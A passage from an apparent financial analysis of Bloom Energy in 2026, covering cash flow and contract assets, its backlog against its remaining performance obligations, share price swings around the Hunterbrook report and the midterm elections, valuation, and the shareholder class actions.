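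Suppose Bloom delivers equipment for $100 million but can bill only $60 million at once and the rest when the plant starts running. It records the full $100 million as revenue. At a 34 percent gross margin, the equipment cost $66 million to supply, so Bloom reports $34 million in gross profit while its cash falls by $6 million. The $40 million it cannot yet bill appears on the balance sheet as a contract asset.

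Bloom's contract assets grew by more than $400 million in the third quarter, Aguilar reports. They were $428 million at the end of June, so they roughly doubled. The increase equals about a third of the quarter's revenue. EconoTimes' *Bloom Energy Reports $27.1 Million Q3 Cash Outflow Despite Earnings Beat* (2026) reports that Edwards also cited growing inventory and unpaid invoices.

The earlier quarters had looked better partly because customers had instead paid before delivery. Deferred revenue and customer deposits rose by $301 million in the first half of 2026, and total operating cash flow was $300 million. Bloom had other sources of cash, but it was also spending on inventory and other needs, and without the advance payments it would have generated almost no operating cash. This suggests that the change in the third quarter was less abrupt than it looks.

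Bloom also spent $153.5 million on factories and equipment in the third quarter, three times as much as in the second. That spending and the operating outflow together used $180.6 million in cash. Over the first nine months, however, Bloom took in about $42 million more than it spent on operations and capital projects. Its cash balance of about $2.5 billion could cover many quarters like the third, although it owes a similar amount in debt.

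The shortage should reverse if customers pay on time. Continued growth in contract assets faster than sales would be more worrying, because it could mean Bloom was delivering equipment to sites that were not ready for it. Aguilar complains that management did not say clearly when it expects to collect the money. The accounts for the next two or three quarters should show whether Bloom is collecting it.

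### What the $20 billion backlog contains

In February 2026, Bloom put its backlog at about $20 billion. Its accounting notes for March 2026 show $492.6 million of remaining performance obligations, which are contracted revenue that a company has not yet earned. These two figures don't show what the other $19.5 billion consists of. Hunterbrook criticized Bloom over the gap, with the backlog about 40 times the remaining obligations.

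The two figures differ largely because they count different things. Backlog is Bloom's own unaudited total of the sales and service it expects. About $6 billion of it is for equipment, and the remaining $14 billion or so is for service. Accounting rules define remaining performance obligations more narrowly. These obligations generally exclude optional purchases and the later years of contracts that customers can cancel without a substantial penalty. Companies may also leave out contracts they expect to last a year or less.

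Bloom's customers can generally renew or cancel their service agreements each year, which probably explains most of the service gap. Nearly all have renewed in the past, so Bloom can expect 20 years of fees from a plant even though the customer is committed to only one year at a time.

The $14 billion is plausible if customers keep renewing. Over 20 years, it is $700 million a year, about three times Bloom's service revenue in 2025. Installed fuel cells and those in the equipment backlog total roughly four gigawatts. If they all ran at full output, $700 million a year would equal 2 cents per kilowatt-hour, the same maintenance cost assumed earlier. But if customers canceled 5 percent of the remaining business each year, the 20-year total would be about $9 billion.

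Service also has a much lower margin than equipment. At 2025 margins, the $14 billion of service would bring about $1.4 billion in gross profit over decades, while the $6 billion of equipment would bring about $2.1 billion, mostly within a few years. The $20 billion total obscures the fact that the equipment backlog is worth more to shareholders than the larger service backlog.

The equipment gap is harder to explain. The $2.65 billion order AEP placed in January is alone more than five times the remaining performance obligations Bloom reported for March. Perhaps Bloom counts such an order only when the customer commits to specific deliveries, or perhaps the terms leave AEP some freedom to withdraw.

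The $492.6 million was a very poor guide to future sales and did not include all of Bloom's business, because Bloom recorded more than twice that amount in revenue during the next three months.

This doesn't prove that the whole $20 billion backlog is sound. Bloom has not published a breakdown by customer, expected delivery dates or the terms on which customers can leave. When it replied to Hunterbrook in July, it referred investors to earlier filings. Bloom warns in its results releases that some of the backlog may not become revenue.

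Bloom has not disclosed a backlog figure since February, according to *Bloom Energy Revenue Jumped 138%* (Jadeja, 2026). On the October call, Sridhar said only that the backlog was growing faster than revenue. If he is right, Bloom must have signed a lot of new business, because it sold $2.66 billion of equipment in the first nine months of 2026, equal to 44 percent of the equipment backlog it had reported in February. Aguilar lists the backlog among the questions management left unanswered in October.

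### The shares in 2026

Bloom's shares rose from about $87 at the start of 2026 to a peak of $351.28, then lost half their value by late November. The infographic in Jadeja's article lists a beta of 3.62, which means that when the overall market moved 1 percent, Bloom's shares tended to move about 3.6 percent. A large one-day rise or fall is therefore weak evidence about the company itself.

| Date | Event | Share price |
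|---|---|---|
| October 13, 2025 | Brookfield agreement | Closed at $109.91, up 26.5% |
| June 30, 2026 | Expansion to $25 billion | Up 12% after hours |
| July 8, 2026 | Hunterbrook investigation | Closed at $254.29, down 5.7% |
| October 22, 2026 | Third-quarter results | About $212 before, $200 after hours |
| November 5, 2026 | Sell-off after the US midterm elections | Down more than 17% during the day |
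| November 23, 2026 | Rebound | $170.59 |

The June expansion surprised investors. Reuters quoted analysts at RBC Capital Markets who called the $25 billion "larger than expectations" (Bafna, 2026). Bloom's shares rose 12 percent after hours, when few investors trade and prices can overshoot.

Eight days later, at about 1 p.m., Hunterbrook published its investigation. Its affiliated fund stood to gain if Bloom's shares fell. The shares fell as a result of the investigation and closed down $15.28, or 5.7 percent, according to Glancy Law's *Bloom Energy Corporation* (2026). Some accounts put the fall at about 12 percent, which may describe a low point during the afternoon or a fall over a longer period. The 5.7 percent loss erased about $4.5 billion of market value, nearly as much as the Brookfield announcement had added the previous October.

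The shares had recovered by September, when Bloom joined the S&P 500. On September 28 they traded at $265.53, valuing the company at about $78 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy Sheds About $5 Billion in Market Cap in One Session* (2026). Investors evidently did not regard the Hunterbrook allegations as fatal, though the price might have been higher without them.

Bloom then fell with other AI stocks. By October 15, shares of companies that supply power equipment to data centers were reversing, according to Moadel's *Bloom Energy Retreats 4% as AI Power Trade Unwinds* (2026). A week later, Bloom's shares dropped 11 percent in the hours before it published its results, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bloom Energy (BE) Q3 2026* (2026). Adjusted earnings were 94 cents a share, about 40 percent above the estimate cited by 24/7 Wall St., yet the shares fell another 7 percent after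 hours. Investors had noticed the negative cash flow, but the wider sell-off probably mattered at least as much, since most of the decline came before the results were out.

#### The midterm elections

The November 3 elections at first seemed likely to help Bloom. The next day, investors reasoned that data centers would need on-site power if politics slowed down the grid, Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Alessio Mastrandrea told MarketWatch (*Bloom Energy's stock is one of the S&P 500's biggest losers*, 2026). By Thursday they were worried that fewer data centers would be built, and Bloom's shares fell more than 17 percent.

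Christopher Dendrinos of RBC pointed to new state leaders who had campaigned on pushing back against data centers. Texas and New Mexico both elected Democratic governors. Bloom was only beginning to ship to Texas, so it had little business to lose there. New Mexico matters more because of Project Jupiter, where Dendrinos saw growing concern about further delays.

Mastrandrea thought demand was fairly safe for the next couple of years, since much of it comes from projects already underway, and that the greater long-term danger was gas turbines becoming easier to buy. That seems right, since an election can delay some sites, but shorter waits for turbines would hurt Bloom everywhere.

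The shares kept falling for most of November and had lost about 29 percent in a month before they rebounded by as much as 19 percent on November 23. Two days later they were falling again, along with those of other AI companies and after an analyst cut a price target, according to the German market report *Bloom Energy* (2026).

#### Are the shares still expensive?

At $170.59, Bloom's shares cost about 52 times the adjusted earnings the company forecasts for 2026, down from 108 times at their peak. Either price makes sense only if earnings keep growing quickly for years.

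Estimates of a fair price for Bloom's shares vary widely. Aguilar's was $97 in October, though he had placed it under review and expected to raise it materially. He wrote that the shares were "at best, priced to perfection." Jadeja cites an average analyst target of $282.69 in November, nearly five times the average in October 2025. Analysts' targets were far below the market price before the shares rose and far above it after they fell.

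The price of $170.59 is 55 percent above the close on the day of the Brookfield announcement. Bloom's market value rose more, from about $26 billion to $50 billion, because the company also had 24 percent more shares outstanding by the end of June. Bloom issued most of the new shares in late 2025, when it persuaded holders of some of its debt to exchange it for stock. The exchange reduced Bloom's debt, but each existing share now represents a smaller part of the company.

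### The investor lawsuits

After the Hunterbrook investigation, investors filed a class action on behalf of people who bought Bloom shares between February 27, 2025, and July 8, 2026. The complaint alleges that Bloom misled investors about its business by obtaining Chinese scandium through intermediaries and understating how much it relied on it. Glancy Law, a plaintiffs' firm looking for clients, describes the case on its website.

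Bloom denies that its supply depends on China. The complaint closely follows Hunterbrook's account, so it adds little independent evidence. To win, the plaintiffs would have to prove that Bloom's statements were false or misleading in a way that mattered to investors, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that the truth coming out caused their losses.

The recovery in the share price could reduce any damages. US law limits damages based on the average share price over the 90 days after the disclosure, and Bloom traded above its July 8 close in late September and early October. Investors who bought near the peak could still claim substantial losses, but those who paid less than the 90-day average generally could not.

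Investors had until September 28 to ask the court to appoint them lead plaintiff, the person or fund that directs the case. Usually the lead plaintiff then files a revised complaint and the company asks the judge to dismiss it, a process that can take a year or more. The shareholder suit filed on December 4 is a separate case, and no court appears to have ruled on the allegations in either.
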